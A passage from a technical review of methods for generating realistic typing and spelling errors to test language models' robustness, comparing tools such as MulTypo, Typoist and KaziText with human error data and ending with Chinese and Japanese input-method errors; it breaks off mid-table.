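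HIVE has no perturbation that drops a letter, even though deletions made up a quarter of the errors in the phone records described earlier. It also covers only the QWERTY layout.

### MulTypo

Zhao and colleagues designed MulTypo to imitate typing on physical keyboards in 12 languages, each with its own layout. The program adds weights and restrictions to the basic procedure:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the typo rate and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
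2. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. It skips one-letter words and any word that contains a digit or a number word such as "three".
3. It picks a position. The first letter has a weight of 0, so it never changes. The second has 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights in between rise evenly.
4. It picks an operation: 28.25% each for substitution, deletion and transposition, and 15.25% for insertion.
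5. It makes the edit. New letters come from the keys directly to the left or right on the same row. A transposition is allowed only if a trained typist would use different hands for the two letters.
6. It rejects edits that change nothing or undo an earlier typo, and tries another operation on the same word.
7. It halves the weight of the damaged word and starts again, until it has made enough typos or failed too many times.

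Zhao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the sentence "One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely." It has ten words, so a typo rate of 10% means one typo. "One" is a number word and can't be chosen. Each of the other nine words is weighted by the square root of its length, and the weights add up to 19.86. "Instructions" has 12 letters and a weight of 3.46, so its chance of being picked is 17%. It would be 11% if every word were equally likely and 26% if the chance were proportional to length.

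Suppose the program picks the sixth letter, "u", which happens about 8% of the time within this word. The keys beside "u" are "y" and "i". The possible results are:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Substitution | instryctions, instrictions |
| Insertion | instruyctions, instruictions |
| Deletion | instrctions |
| Transposition | instrcutions |

The transposition is allowed because the right hand types "u" and the left hand types "c". Zhao and colleagues show the same result. At a typo rate of 40%, the program would need three more typos. With its weight halved, "instructions" would have about a 10% chance of being picked again.

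The rule that protects numbers covers any word that contains a number word, so it would also protect "money" and "phone" (which contain "one"), "often" and "attention" ("ten"), and "weight" ("eight"). The English list leaves out "half", "quarter" and "twice", which can matter just as much in a maths problem.

MulTypo can also misplace a space. Before a transposition, it adds the following space to the end of the word, so the last letter can swap with the space. A German example in the paper turns "der Teile" into "de rTeile". MulTypo doesn't join words by omitting the space between them, though people do this fairly often.

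Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with a baseline that makes the same four kinds of edit without using the keyboard layout. The baseline's random typos reduced the performance of the model Qwen3-4B on reading comprehension and maths significantly more than MulTypo's did, at every typo rate. The difference wasn't significant on natural language inference or multiple-choice knowledge questions.

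In a separate experiment with a small Gemma model, the maths score at a typo rate of 70% was 12.0 with random typos and 38.8 with MulTypo. Hu and colleagues found a gap of only half a point between random letters and neighbouring keys, but they used much lower error rates and changed only the choice of letter, whereas MulTypo also differs from its baseline in other ways. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether the baseline leaves numbers unchanged. If it doesn't, many of the wrong answers with random typos may come from altered numbers, and the gap in scores would have little to do with how human the typos look.

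### How natural readers found MulTypo's typos

To find out whether MulTypo's errors look human, Zhao and colleagues showed each participant 30 sentences, 15 with typos from MulTypo and 15 with typos from the random baseline. Each set contained five sentences at each typo rate of 10%, 40% and 70%. At least 15 people per language marked the typos in each sentence as natural or unnatural. The table gives the average number of sentences out of 15 that participants judged natural, for five of the languages.

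| Language | MulTypo | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

In English, readers accepted two thirds of MulTypo's sentences and a third of those with random typos. In Arabic, readers slightly preferred the random typos, though the difference wasn't significant.

Zhao and colleagues mention seven languages in the text of their paper, with a significant advantage in six, but their results table has twelve, with a significant advantage in eleven. The mismatch is in both the preprint and the published version. Twelve is probably correct, because the paper also lists the age and fluency of participants in all twelve languages. The text is probably left over from an earlier draft.

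Some of those participants did not know the language well enough to judge reliably. Nine of the 15 for Georgian, and eight of the 15 each for Armenian and Bengali, were non-native speakers with basic skills. They may have found it hard to tell a likely typo from an unlikely one, or even to notice a typo. The English results are more reliable because all 28 participants were native or near-native speakers.

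Zhao and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the sentences. It favoured MulTypo in all twelve languages, and the English figures were 13.5 against 7.2. The table's caption describes these figures as counts out of ten runs, but 13.5 is more than ten, so they are probably numbers of sentences out of 15, as in the human study.

### Rules for spelling mistakes

MulTypo assumes that the typist knows how to spell every word. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added rules for writers who don't. One of their programs follows a classification of spelling errors by native and non-native writers of English. It drops one of two consonants ("ck" becomes "k"), drops a final "e", doubles consonants, confuses "s", "c" and "z", and swaps vowels. Swaps among "a", "e" and "i" make up 60% of the vowel substitutions. The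 program picks each category about as often as it occurs in the classification, and mixes in random typing errors. At a high setting, "Translate this" becomes "Tranzlate dhiss".

For errors based on sound, they asked a language model to imitate beginners with various first languages. For a Polish speaker, it wrote "Translejt de follouing lajn" for "Translate the following line". Other programs simplified the phrasing or made it more casual, and a control program made typing errors with no spelling rules. The main text describes the control as random substitutions, but according to the appendix it swaps, drops and doubles letters and replaces them with letters from neighbouring keys. This makes it closer to a simple keyboard typo generator than to random substitution.

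Schmidtová and colleagues put the errors in the instructions and left the text to be translated clean, whereas Zhao and colleagues did the reverse. Schmidtová's team tested six models on three language pairs, with 500 passages each. For each type of error, they measured the correlation between translation quality and the damaged prompt's similarity to the original. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the prompt became less similar to the original.

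| Type of error | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Control typing errors | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | 0.75 |
| Spelling rules | 0.49 |
| Simplified phrasing | 0.18 |

They conclude that models handle realistic errors better because such errors appeared in their training data. The evidence for this is weak. Spelling by sound is meant to be realistic, yet its correlation is almost the same as the control's. The control program also ran at error probabilities from 0 to 100% per character, while the spelling rules ran from 0 to 40%, and a wider range usually produces a higher correlation. The correlation also measures only how regularly quality falls and doesn't show the size of the drop.

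Even 40% per character is far above any rate measured in ordinary writing. At that setting, about 92% of five-letter words would contain an error if a rule applied to every letter. The true share is lower because the program skips letters that no rule covers. Schmidtová and colleagues chose the range by hand as plausible and did not fit it to a count of real errors. They used generated errors partly because real examples from learners are hard to obtain.

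Most of the loss came from models adding remarks such as "here is your translation" or answering in the wrong language. The translations changed little. Models often translated correctly even when the instruction was unreadable ("Reaajaky fgo trormm"), probably because the language names and the source text were intact. The choice among the four original prompts affected quality more than most realistic errors did. Typos in an instruction may therefore do less harm than typos in a question whose details the model needs.

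### Typoist, a simulated typist

The generators described so far edit finished text. Typoist, a simulated typist by Shi and colleagues, types a given phrase on a touchscreen keyboard and makes errors as it goes. Its vision module looks at the keys or the text, its finger module taps, and its working memory of what it has typed fades with time. A controller determines where the model looks, where its finger moves and when it presses backspace.

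Each source of error has its own rule:

- **Missed keys.** A finger lands around its target with a spread y after a movement that takes time x. The rule is (y − y₀)¹⁻ᵏ(x − x₀)ᵏ = F, where F is lower for more precise users. The product is fixed, so a faster movement has a wider spread. The finger may then hit a neighbouring key or no key at all.
- **Double taps and swapped letters.** The probability of each is 1 − e⁻ᵏᵛ, which rises with the speed v of the finger.
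- **Forgotten letters.** The probability is 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ, where t is the time since the typist last checked the text. If k were 0.01 per second, for example, a typist who had not checked for ten seconds would have about a 10% chance of skipping the next letter.
- **Overlooked errors.** The probability of missing a typo while checking is p₀e⁻ᵀ, where T is the time spent reading, so a longer look catches more errors. A separate constant sets how often the typist fails to see that a finger has slipped.

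Shi and colleagues trained the controller of Typoist, a simulated typist, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score for its actions. The score rises with the accuracy of the text and falls with the time taken, so a simulated typist that gives more weight to speed leaves more errors behind. In one simulation, Typoist types "welcome to chi". It leaves out the "l" and hits "e" instead of "w", but corrects both errors. Then it taps the final "i" twice, fails to detect the extra letter, and submits the phrase with the error.

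To imitate a group of people, Shi and colleagues adjusted the settings until the simulated typing came close to the group's speed, error rates and use of backspace. They then compared the results with the human records in their TypingError benchmark. Agreement on those measures isn't a fully independent test, because it partly results from the fitting. The table gives error rates in percent for two of the groups.

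| Operation | Young adults, no corrections | Typoist | Phone volunteers, backspace allowed | Typoist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 3.47 | 2.50 | 1.78 | 6.38 |
| Deletion | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Insertion | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Transposition | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Typoist imitates the young adults well, but not the text that the phone volunteers submitted. About 99% of its remaining errors are substitutions, compared with 47% of the volunteers'. Shi and colleagues count a result as human-like if it lies within one standard deviation of the human average, and only the substitution rate fails this test. But the volunteers' insertion rates varied so much, with an average of 0.97% and a standard deviation of 1.99 percentage points, that a rate of zero would also pass.

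This mismatch matters to anyone who wants to use Typoist on benchmark questions, which need the errors that remain in submitted text.

The simulated autocorrection is also unrealistically accurate. It replaces a typed word with the intended one whenever the two are at most two edits apart, so unlike a real keyboard, it never inserts a wrong word.

### Readers' judgements and measured error profiles

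Zhao and colleagues checked their generator by asking readers, while Shi and colleagues compared theirs with counts of human errors. A generator can pass one check and fail the other. A program that only turned "the" into "teh" would probably produce typos that look natural to readers, but it wouldn't match the human counts because people make more than one kind of typo. A program that used each operation in the same proportions as people do, but chose substitute letters at random, would match the counts of operations and still produce unlikely typos such as "queskion".

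The human study of MulTypo shows that readers of most languages tested find its typos more believable than random ones. It doesn't show how close they come to real typos, because participants saw no sentences with real human errors. MulTypo scored ten out of 15 in English, but without knowing whether readers would have accepted ten or 14 sentences with real errors, we can't tell how much room it has to improve. Participants also found sentences less natural as the typo rate rose, and they might have rejected real typos too if seven out of ten words contained one.

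Readers can also judge only the errors they notice. If Baba and Suzuki are right that writers tend to overlook missing letters in the middle of words, readers probably overlook many of them too.

Checking MulTypo's settings against the human counts in the earlier sections gives a different picture from the readers' verdict.

| Feature | MulTypo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Transpositions | 28% of the operations it picks | About 2% of errors in the phone records |
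| Substitutions | 28% of the operations it picks | 47% of errors in the phone records |
| Substitutions that use a neighbouring key | All, and only on the same row | 58%, for 14 typists copying articles |
| Errors in the first letter | None, apart from side effects of moved spaces | 1.4% to 15%, depending on the text |
| Risk for an 11-letter word compared with a six-letter word | 1.35 times as high | 4.4 times as high in TOEFL essays with a score of 3 |

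The phone records are an imperfect comparison for a generator that imitates physical keyboards, and the essays include mistakes as well as slips. MulTypo may also make fewer transpositions than it selects, because it tries another operation when the first is invalid. But the square root is hard to justify even for pure slips. If every keystroke were equally likely to be wrong, an 11-letter word would be 1.83 times as likely to contain an error as a six-letter word.

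These differences can change the measured loss of accuracy. In the HIVE results, transposing letters reduced accuracy about half as much as substituting neighbouring keys. A test with too many transpositions and too few substitutions would therefore tend to understate the harm, although HIVE gives no figure for deletions, which MulTypo also makes often.

MulTypo's source code is public, so a tester can adjust its weights to match typing data from the intended users, then count the errors in its output to confirm the match.

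## Generating spelling errors with models learned from real mistakes

A noise model can learn from pairs of misspelled and correct text instead of following handwritten rules, but its output still counts as a synthetic perturbation.

### Counting edits: the noisy channel

The oldest such models come from spelling correction. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, treat a typo as a correct word altered by noise during typing. Given a typo t, their program picks the word c that maximises P(c) × P(t | c). P(c) depends on how common the word is, and P(t | c) is the probability that someone who means c types t. A program that generates errors starts with c, so it needs only P(t | c).

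Kernighan and colleagues estimate P(t | c) from four tables of counts, called confusion matrices, one for each edit operation. They divide each count by the number of opportunities for that edit:

- Substitution: how often people typed x for y, divided by how often y occurs.
- Deletion: how often people typed "xy" as "x", divided by how often "xy" occurs.
- Insertion: how often people typed "x" as "xy", divided by how often x occurs.
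- Transposition: how often people typed "xy" as "yx", divided by how often "xy" occurs.

The counts come from Associated Press news text. The table shows what people typed in place of "o", a letter that occurs about 10 million times in the training text.

| Letter typed for "o" | Count | Probability for each "o" | Share of substitutions for "o" |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 93 | 0.0000093 | 31% |
| a | 76 | 0.0000076 | 25% |
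| i | 49 | 0.0000049 | 16% |
| u | 43 | 0.0000043 | 14% |
| p | 15 | 0.0000015 | 5% |
| Any other | 23 | 0.0000023 | 8% |

"Across" contains one "o", so the probability of typing it as "acress" is 93 / 10,000,000, or about once in 108,000 attempts. "Acress" can also come from "actress" if the typist drops the "t" after the "c", which has a probability of 55 / 470,000, about 13 times as high.

News agencies publish few typos, so these probabilities are far too low for a test. A tester can divide the probability of each possible edit to a word by the total for all possible edits. This gives a distribution over misspellings, given that the word contains an error. The tester sets the word error rate separately.

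The substitution matrix also shows that keyboard rules miss common errors such as "seperate". People replaced "a" 636 times, and in 388 of those cases (61%) they typed "e". They typed a neighbouring key ("q", "w", "s" or "z") only 13 times.

Kernighan and colleagues had no list of corrected errors, so they started with the words that a spell checker rejected. They first assumed that all edits were equally likely, had the program guess the corrections, counted the edits in those guesses, and repeated the process with the new counts. The counts therefore include edits from the program's wrong guesses. They leave out errors that produce another real word, because the spell checker accepts those, and words with two or more edits.

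The edit probabilities are still informative. On 329 typos with two possible corrections, the program agreed with the majority of three human judges 87% of the time, compared with 75% when it ignored P(t | c).

### Longer edits and position in the word

In these tables, typing "e" for "o" is equally likely in every word. *An Improved Error Model for Noisy Channel Spelling Correction* (Brill and Moore, 2000) assigns a probability to replacing one string of letters with another, depending on whether the string is at the start, middle or end of the word. For example, people often write "reluctent" for "reluctant" but rarely "entler" for "antler". The model can also account for misspellings based on sound. To get the probability of "fisikle" for "physical", it splits "physical" into ph-y-s-i-c-al and multiplies the probabilities of "f" for "ph", "i" for "y", "k" for "c" and so on.

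To train the model, Brill and Moore align each misspelling with the correct word and widen every mismatch to include neighbouring letters. If someone types "akgsual" for "actual", they count not only "k" for "c" but also "ak" for "ac" and "akg" for "ac", giving each a fraction of a count. Replacements that recur in many words therefore accumulate higher counts than accidental ones.

They trained on 80% of a list of 10,000 common misspellings and tested on the rest. Their model ranked the right word first in 95.0% of cases, compared with 89.5% for a model limited to the kinds of edits in the older tables. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, still present their model as an important extension of the basic one.

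Brill and Moore's model needs extra work before it can generate errors. They left out the probability of each way of splitting a word, because a poor estimate made correction slightly worse than leaving it out. A corrector can work without that probability, but a generator has to choose a split before it can misspell a word. Lists of common misspellings also overrepresent mistakes relative to slips, so a generator trained on such a list would produce too few slips.

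### Statistics from search logs

Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, fitted a generator to searches made within HubSpot's software. They paired similar queries by the same user, much as in the medical search logs, but kept only pairs that differed by a single edit and in which one query was at least 15 times as popular as the other. The 94 million queries yielded about 195,000 pairs, of which 39% were substitutions, 33% insertions, 18% deletions and 11% transpositions. The generator picks an operation, a position and a wrong letter according to the frequencies in these pairs, and makes one typo per query on average.

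A generator of this kind leaves out the types of error missing from its data. Kuznetsov and Urdiales discarded pairs in which the rarer query was the beginning of the popular one, such as "jac" and "jack", because the user might have stopped typing. They also discarded pairs in which the rarer query contained the whole popular one. The data therefore has no examples of missing final letters or of extra letters at either end of a query.

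To see whether the fitted typos were better than random ones, they trained one spelling corrector on each kind and tested both on human errors:

| Test errors | Trained on fitted typos | Trained on random typos |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot queries | 56.8% corrected | 43.7% corrected |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 65.9% | 63.6% |
| Aspell list | 40.3% | 37.7% |
| Birkbeck list | 33.3% | 29.3% |

The generator's statistics come from the same 195,000 pairs as the HubSpot queries, so the 13-point gain on those queries is not a fair measure. The 2- to 4-point gains on the three outside lists are a better guide to how much the statistics carry over to other writers.

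Kuznetsov and Urdiales also applied the English error statistics to Russian, Arabic and Greek by matching keys by their position on each layout. This makes sense for slips of the finger, but not for spelling mistakes based on sound. English writers often confuse "a" and "e", but the same keys on a Russian keyboard type "ф" and "у", which don't sound alike, so Russian writers have no reason to confuse them.

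### Profiles from grammar-correction corpora

Researchers who build grammar checkers have collected texts in which annotators marked and corrected each error. Náplava, Popel and colleagues used such texts in English, Czech, German and Russian to build a tool called KaziText, described in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021). It covers eight kinds of error: accents (such as the marks on Czech letters), capitals, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spaces, word order, and other common replacements such as "a" for "the". For each group of writers, KaziText stores the frequency of each kind of error in a file called a profile.

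To corrupt a sentence, KaziText first draws an error rate from a distribution fitted to how much error rates vary between sentences in the corpus. Some sentences therefore stay almost clean while others get many errors, as in real writing. A tester can raise or lower the average rate and switch off kinds of error, for example to leave only spelling and spacing errors.

A profile reflects the writers whose errors it was learned from, and most of these writers were language learners writing essays. In English, the share of tokens (words and punctuation marks) with an error was 4.7% for native-speaking students and up to 11.7% for learners. In Czech, it was 5.8% for native students, 15.6% in web discussions and 22.1% for learners. These figures include grammar and punctuation errors, so they are not misspelling rates.

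Náplava and colleagues then measured how much the performance of existing language-processing systems dropped. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. F1 combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Task | Errors in the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the dictionary form of Czech words | Learner profile, at the learners' own rate | About 20 times as many wrong answers |
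| Labelling parts of speech in Czech | Learner profile, at the learners' own rate | About 8 times as many wrong answers |
| Finding the dictionary form of Czech words | Accent errors only, at the rate in the corpus | Accuracy about 7% lower |
| Translating Czech into English | Web-discussion profile with all accents removed | About 10 BLEU points lower |
| Finding names in English and Czech | All text in lower case | F1 32 to 43 points lower |
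| Finding names in German | All text in lower case | F1 9 points lower |

The error multiples are large partly because the systems made few errors on clean text. Removing every accent or capital is a stress test rather than noise fitted to real mistakes, although people often leave out Czech accents online. Lowercasing text hurts performance less in German because the language capitalises all nouns, so capitals are a weaker sign of a name.

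Performance fell roughly in proportion to the share of edited tokens, up to the highest rate tested, 30%. Different mixes of errors produced similar drops at the same rate, and Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix. That may hold for mixtures of many kinds of error, but results for single kinds show that it is not a general rule. Recognizing names depends on capitalization, and Hu and colleagues also found that the harm varied with the type of edit. A tester with limited time should still set the error rate correctly before refining the mix.

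### Training on fitted noise or correcting first

KaziText can also produce training data. Náplava and colleagues trained one translation system partly on KaziText's errors and another on clean text. They ran the second system both with and without a grammar corrector applied to its input. They tested all three setups on 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into the translation website Reverso, and on human-corrected versions of the same sentences.

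| System | BLEU on users' sentences | BLEU on corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained partly on KaziText errors | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with a corrector first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Users' errors lowered the clean system's score by 7.6 points. Training on fitted noise recovered 3.7 of those points, and the corrector recovered 0.8. Both lowered the score on corrected sentences by about half a point. The experiment shows that KaziText's errors have something in common with real ones. It doesn't show that fitting the noise to real errors helped, because it includes no system trained on random errors.

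The corrector did better than noise training on finding names and analysing grammar, where little training data exists. Náplava and colleagues suggest that a small system struggles to learn its task and the errors at once. With artificial errors, both remedies outperformed the system trained on clean text once the error rate reached a threshold of at most about 5% of tokens. Below that threshold, they may hurt performance. Noise training worked best when its error rate was close to the corpus's own.

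All of these systems predate today's chatbots, so the size of their losses says little about current language models.

### Models that translate right text into wrong text

A neural network can learn to make errors from the corrected texts used to train grammar checkers. Each original sentence and its correction are swapped, so the network learns to turn correct sentences into wrong ones. Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018), in *Wronging a Right*, trained a small network this way on about 450,000 words of learners' English exam answers. It produced sentences such as "She promissed to turn over a new leaf."

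At each step the network assigns a probability to every word it could write next. Always taking the most probable word produces few errors and little variety. The usual remedy is to sample at random with a setting called temperature, τ, which changes each probability p to p^(1/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the correct word has a probability of 0.6 and a misspelling has 0.3, the misspelling is half as likely as the correct word at τ = 1. At τ = 0.05, the value Kasewa and colleagues used, it is about a millionth as likely (0.5²⁰). At that setting, the only errors that appear are those the network rates nearly as probable as the correct word, or more probable.

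Spelling errors made up 11% of the errors in the exam answers but only 1% to 4% of the errors in samples of the network's output, depending on the sampling method. Kasewa and colleagues explain that the network worked with whole words and could produce only misspellings found in the exam answers. The words misspelled in those answers came up less often in the other texts they gave it.

Larger models that work with word fragments avoid that limit. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2-based models on 9,000 to 33,000 human error sentences in each of Estonian, Ukrainian and German. The models sampled each token from the 50 most probable at temperature τ = 1. Luhtaru and colleagues then labelled 100 Estonian sentences from each of several generators. Depending on the generator, 25% to 45% of the edits were problematic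 because they invented content, swapped synonyms, made optional changes, or distorted words beyond recognition.

A learned noise model also offers a way to share the error patterns in private text. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (2017) suggests this as a way to anonymise a corpus. A chatbot company could publish a table of edit probabilities from its users' prompts without releasing the prompts. Publishing a neural network trained on the prompts would be riskier, since it may reproduce some of them.

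### Asking a language model for typos

Prompting needs no training data beyond a few examples. Luhtaru and colleagues first showed GPT-3.5 two examples at a temperature of 0.1 and found that some kinds of error were missing from its output. They then named the missing kinds in the prompt, used four examples and raised the temperature to 1. The GPT models made fewer problematic edits than the trained Llama models, but their mix of errors was less like the mix humans make.

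Language models also have trouble matching a target rate or mix of errors. *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection* (2025) describes an attempt to make GPT-4o insert different kinds of errors into Arabic essays in set proportions. The similarity between the requested and actual proportions was at most 20% when the prompt asked for all kinds at once, and reached 86% with fewer kinds. GPT-4o mostly ignored requests to join or split words. The researchers eventually asked for one kind of error at a time. In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), generated essays generally had fewer errors per 100 words than real ones, even though the generators had learned from marked errors.

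For a benchmark, a swapped synonym or a missing detail is worse than an unrealistic typo, because it can change the right answer. A tester can compare each output with the original word by word and reject any sentence in which a word changed by more than, say, three edits. That catches most swapped words but also rejects some badly distorted but genuine misspellings. It is safer to ask the model only for misspellings of single words, check them, and insert them into the text with a program.

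### Checking a noise model against held-out errors

Before fitting a noise model, a tester should set aside all the errors of some writers for evaluation. People repeat their own misspellings, so if a writer's errors appeared in both the fitting and evaluation data, the model could score well by memorising them.

The most direct check is held-out likelihood, the probability that the model gives to errors it has never seen. For n held-out pairs of a typo t and a correct word c, the average is

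L = (1/n) × Σ log₂ P(t | c)

where P(t | c) assumes that the word contains an error. The uniform random generator described earlier makes "seperate" once in 800 attempts, which contributes −9.6. A fitted model that makes it once in 20 attempts contributes −4.3. If a model cannot produce one of the held-out errors at all, L is minus infinity, so this check exposes models with too few distinct errors. Kernighan and colleagues avoided such zeros by smoothing, which gives unseen edits a small count. Correction accuracy, which Brill and Moore reported, is a weaker check because it requires only that the right word outrank the others.

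Many companies don't reveal the probabilities a prompted model assigns to its outputs. A tester can instead ask the model for several hundred misspellings of the same word and compare how often each one appears with how often people make it.

The tester should next compare the shares of each operation and position. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing* uses for kinds of error, summarizes the difference in one number, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A small value can hide a large difference in one operation. For example, the divergence between the HubSpot shares and a generator that uses each operation 25% of the time is only about 0.04, although the generator makes more than twice as many transpositions. The tester should therefore also look at the shares themselves and calculate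 the divergence between two halves of the human data for comparison.

Comparing generated errors with real ones one statistic at a time can miss unlikely combinations of features, which a classifier may find. The tester trains the classifier on equal numbers of real and generated errors in similar text, then tests it on new examples. Accuracy of about 50% means the classifier has found no difference. If accuracy is 80%, the features most useful to the classifier show what to fix in the generator.

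People can also tell generated sentences from real ones, but less reliably. Kasewa and colleagues mixed 50 generated sentences with 50 real ones and asked a person to pick out the generated ones. The judge found only 14% to 28% of them, even though the network made far too few spelling errors. Someone who reads one sentence at a time can't easily notice that spelling errors are too rare across the whole set.

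Judges also need real errors for comparison, which the human study of MulTypo lacked. In *CLFEC* (2026), two annotators each rated 71.5% of generated errors in Chinese professional writing as natural. They rated 89.5% and 79.5% of real errors as natural, so the generated errors fell short of real ones by 18 and 8 points, which is less than their 28.5-point gap from 100%.

Finally, generated errors should affect other systems the way real errors do. Luhtaru and colleagues trained grammar correctors on equal numbers of sentences with either human or generated errors. In Estonian, the correctors trained on generated errors fixed spelling about as well as the one trained on human errors, but were much worse at fixing word order and missing punctuation. In Ukrainian, they were much worse overall.

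The equivalent for a robustness test is to compare how much generated and natural errors lower a system's score. A tester could do this with the Reverso sentences by inserting generated errors into the corrected versions, at the rate at which users made errors, and checking whether the clean translation system again scores about 43.3. The other checks would still be needed, because errors that are too mild can lower the score by the same amount if the generator makes too many of them.

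## Testing Chinese and Japanese: input-method and look-alike character errors

The generators described so far edit letters, because in alphabetic scripts each key press normally puts one letter on the screen. Chinese and Japanese use thousands of characters, so people type sounds or strokes, and an input method converts these into characters. Typing errors go through this conversion too before they reach the text. Zhao and colleagues therefore limited MulTypo to scripts in which typos depend mainly on the keyboard layout.

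### From keys to characters

Most people type Chinese in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. If they enter "shishi", without tone marks, the software lists words spelled that way, such as 事实 ("fact") and 实施 ("carry out"), and they pick one. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *READIN* that pinyin programs differ in which words they list for the same letters, and in what order. Typists can also enter just the initials of a common word or phrase, such as "wm" for 我们 (wǒmen, "we").

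With other, shape-based input methods, the typist enters a character's strokes or components. 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") have the same strokes in the same order and differ only in which horizontal line is longer, so someone typing by strokes has to choose between them in the list of candidates.

Japanese mixes kanji, which are characters of Chinese origin, with kana, which stand for syllables. On a computer keyboard, most people spell words in Latin letters. The software turns "sanka" into the kana さんか and then offers matching kanji, including 参加 ("participation") and 酸化 ("oxidation"). On phones, many people enter kana directly.

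### Where the errors arise

The Chinese examples below come from Si and colleagues. The Japanese ones come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026).

| What goes wrong | Intended text | Keys | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters change places | 第二 (dì èr, "second") | "dire" for "dier" | 地热 (dì rè, "geothermal") |
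| Finger hits a neighbouring key | 乗せる (noseru, "place on") | "nosetu" for "noseru" | の節 (no setsu, a particle and "section") |
| Two syllables become one | 提额 (tí é, "raise the limit") | "tie" | 贴 (tiē, "stick") |
| Initials fit several phrases | 要尽力 (yào jìn lì, "must try hard") | "yjl" | 药剂量 (yào jì liàng, "drug dose") |
| Typist picks the wrong word | 里程 (lǐchéng, "mileage") | "licheng" | 历程 (lìchéng, "course of events") |
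| Typist accepts the wrong kanji | 機械学習 (kikai gakushū, "machine learning") | "kikaigakushuu" | 機会学習 ("learning opportunities") |
| Typist forgets to switch to English | minecraft | "minecraft" | みねcらft (meaningless) |

In the third row, the typist probably pressed all the right keys, since "tí é" and "tiē" use the same letters. Word boundaries cause similar trouble in Japanese, which is written without spaces between words. The kana ここではきもの can mean "footwear here" (koko de hakimono) or "as for here, clothes" (koko de wa kimono), depending on where the software divides them.

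Si and colleagues examined 240 typed examples from six people. In 56% of the errors, the typist entered the right pinyin but selected the wrong word. In the other 44%, the pinyin was wrong. The participants typed full pinyin 69% of the time and abbreviations 31%.

A program that inserts, deletes or swaps characters in finished text reproduces almost none of these errors. Swapping the two characters of 参加 gives 加参, which a person would produce only by typing two syllables in the wrong order. A real slip often replaces an entire word. Typing "t" for "r" changes one keystroke but turns 乗せる into の節, which is three character edits away. Character error rates in these languages therefore aren't comparable with those in English.

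Input-method software can only output characters it has stored, so practically every wrong character in typed Chinese is a valid one. In Japanese, the main exception is stray Latin letters, as in みねcらft. Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *CSCD-NS*, usefully distinguish errors by whether the wrong characters form a word. An error is word-level if they do, as with 历程 for 里程. It is character-level if they don't, as with 玩善 for 完善 (wánshàn, "perfect"), or if the wrong word is a single character. Word-level errors, like "form" for "from" in English, can be detected only from context.

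### Similar sounds and similar shapes

People writing by hand have no software to suggest words, and they can confuse characters that look alike. *Chinese Spelling Check Evaluation at SIGHAN Bake-off 2013* (Wu, Liu and Lee, 2013) quotes a sentence in which a student wrote 象微 for 象徵 ("symbolise") and 一夕之門 for 一夕之間 ("overnight"). 微 (wéi) and 徵 (zhēng) look similar but sound different, as do 門 (mén) and 間 (jiān), so a pinyin typist would be very unlikely to make either error. Software that reads scanned pages can make the same kind of mistake because it also works from shapes.

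The two kinds of error overlap because many characters share a component that hints at their sound. One student essay, for example, has 措折 for 挫折 ("setback"), where the wrong character looks like the right one and is also pronounced cuò.

Hu, Meng and Zhou compared errors in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with those in three older test sets of student and learner essays. They called two sounds similar if their pinyin differed by one edit and dissimilar if it differed by more.

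| | Weibo posts | Student and learner essays |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong character sounds the same or similar | Over 97% | Lower in all three sets |
| Wrong character sounds dissimilar | 2.2% | Higher in all three sets |
| Wrong characters form a valid word | 49.4% | 23.3% on average |

They tagged errors by sound, not shape, so the figures don't show how many of the similar-sounding characters also look alike. But errors based only on shape make up at most 2.2% of the Weibo errors. Hu, Meng and Zhou attribute the high share of similar-sounding errors to the input software, which uses context to correct small slips in the pinyin. The software also tends to suggest real words, so it would hardly ever offer 错勿, which one of the essays has in place of the identical-sounding 错误 (cuòwù, "mistake").

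*Introduction to SIGHAN 2015 Bake-off for Chinese Spelling Check* (Tseng, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports that the essays in the newest of the three sets come from a computer-based exam, so the contrast between essays and posts isn't simply one between handwriting and typing. One candidate wrote 我真的洗碗 ("I really wash dishes") for 我真的希望 ("I really hope"). "Xǐwǎn" and "xīwàng" differ in the tones of both syllables and in whether the second ends in -n or -ng, distinctions that foreign learners often miss. The Weibo writers differ from the essay writers in language background and age as well as in how they entered the text.

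### The main collections

Researchers studying Chinese spelling correction have long used the three SIGHAN test sets, named after a group of specialists in Chinese language processing that held competitions in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

| Collection | Source | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
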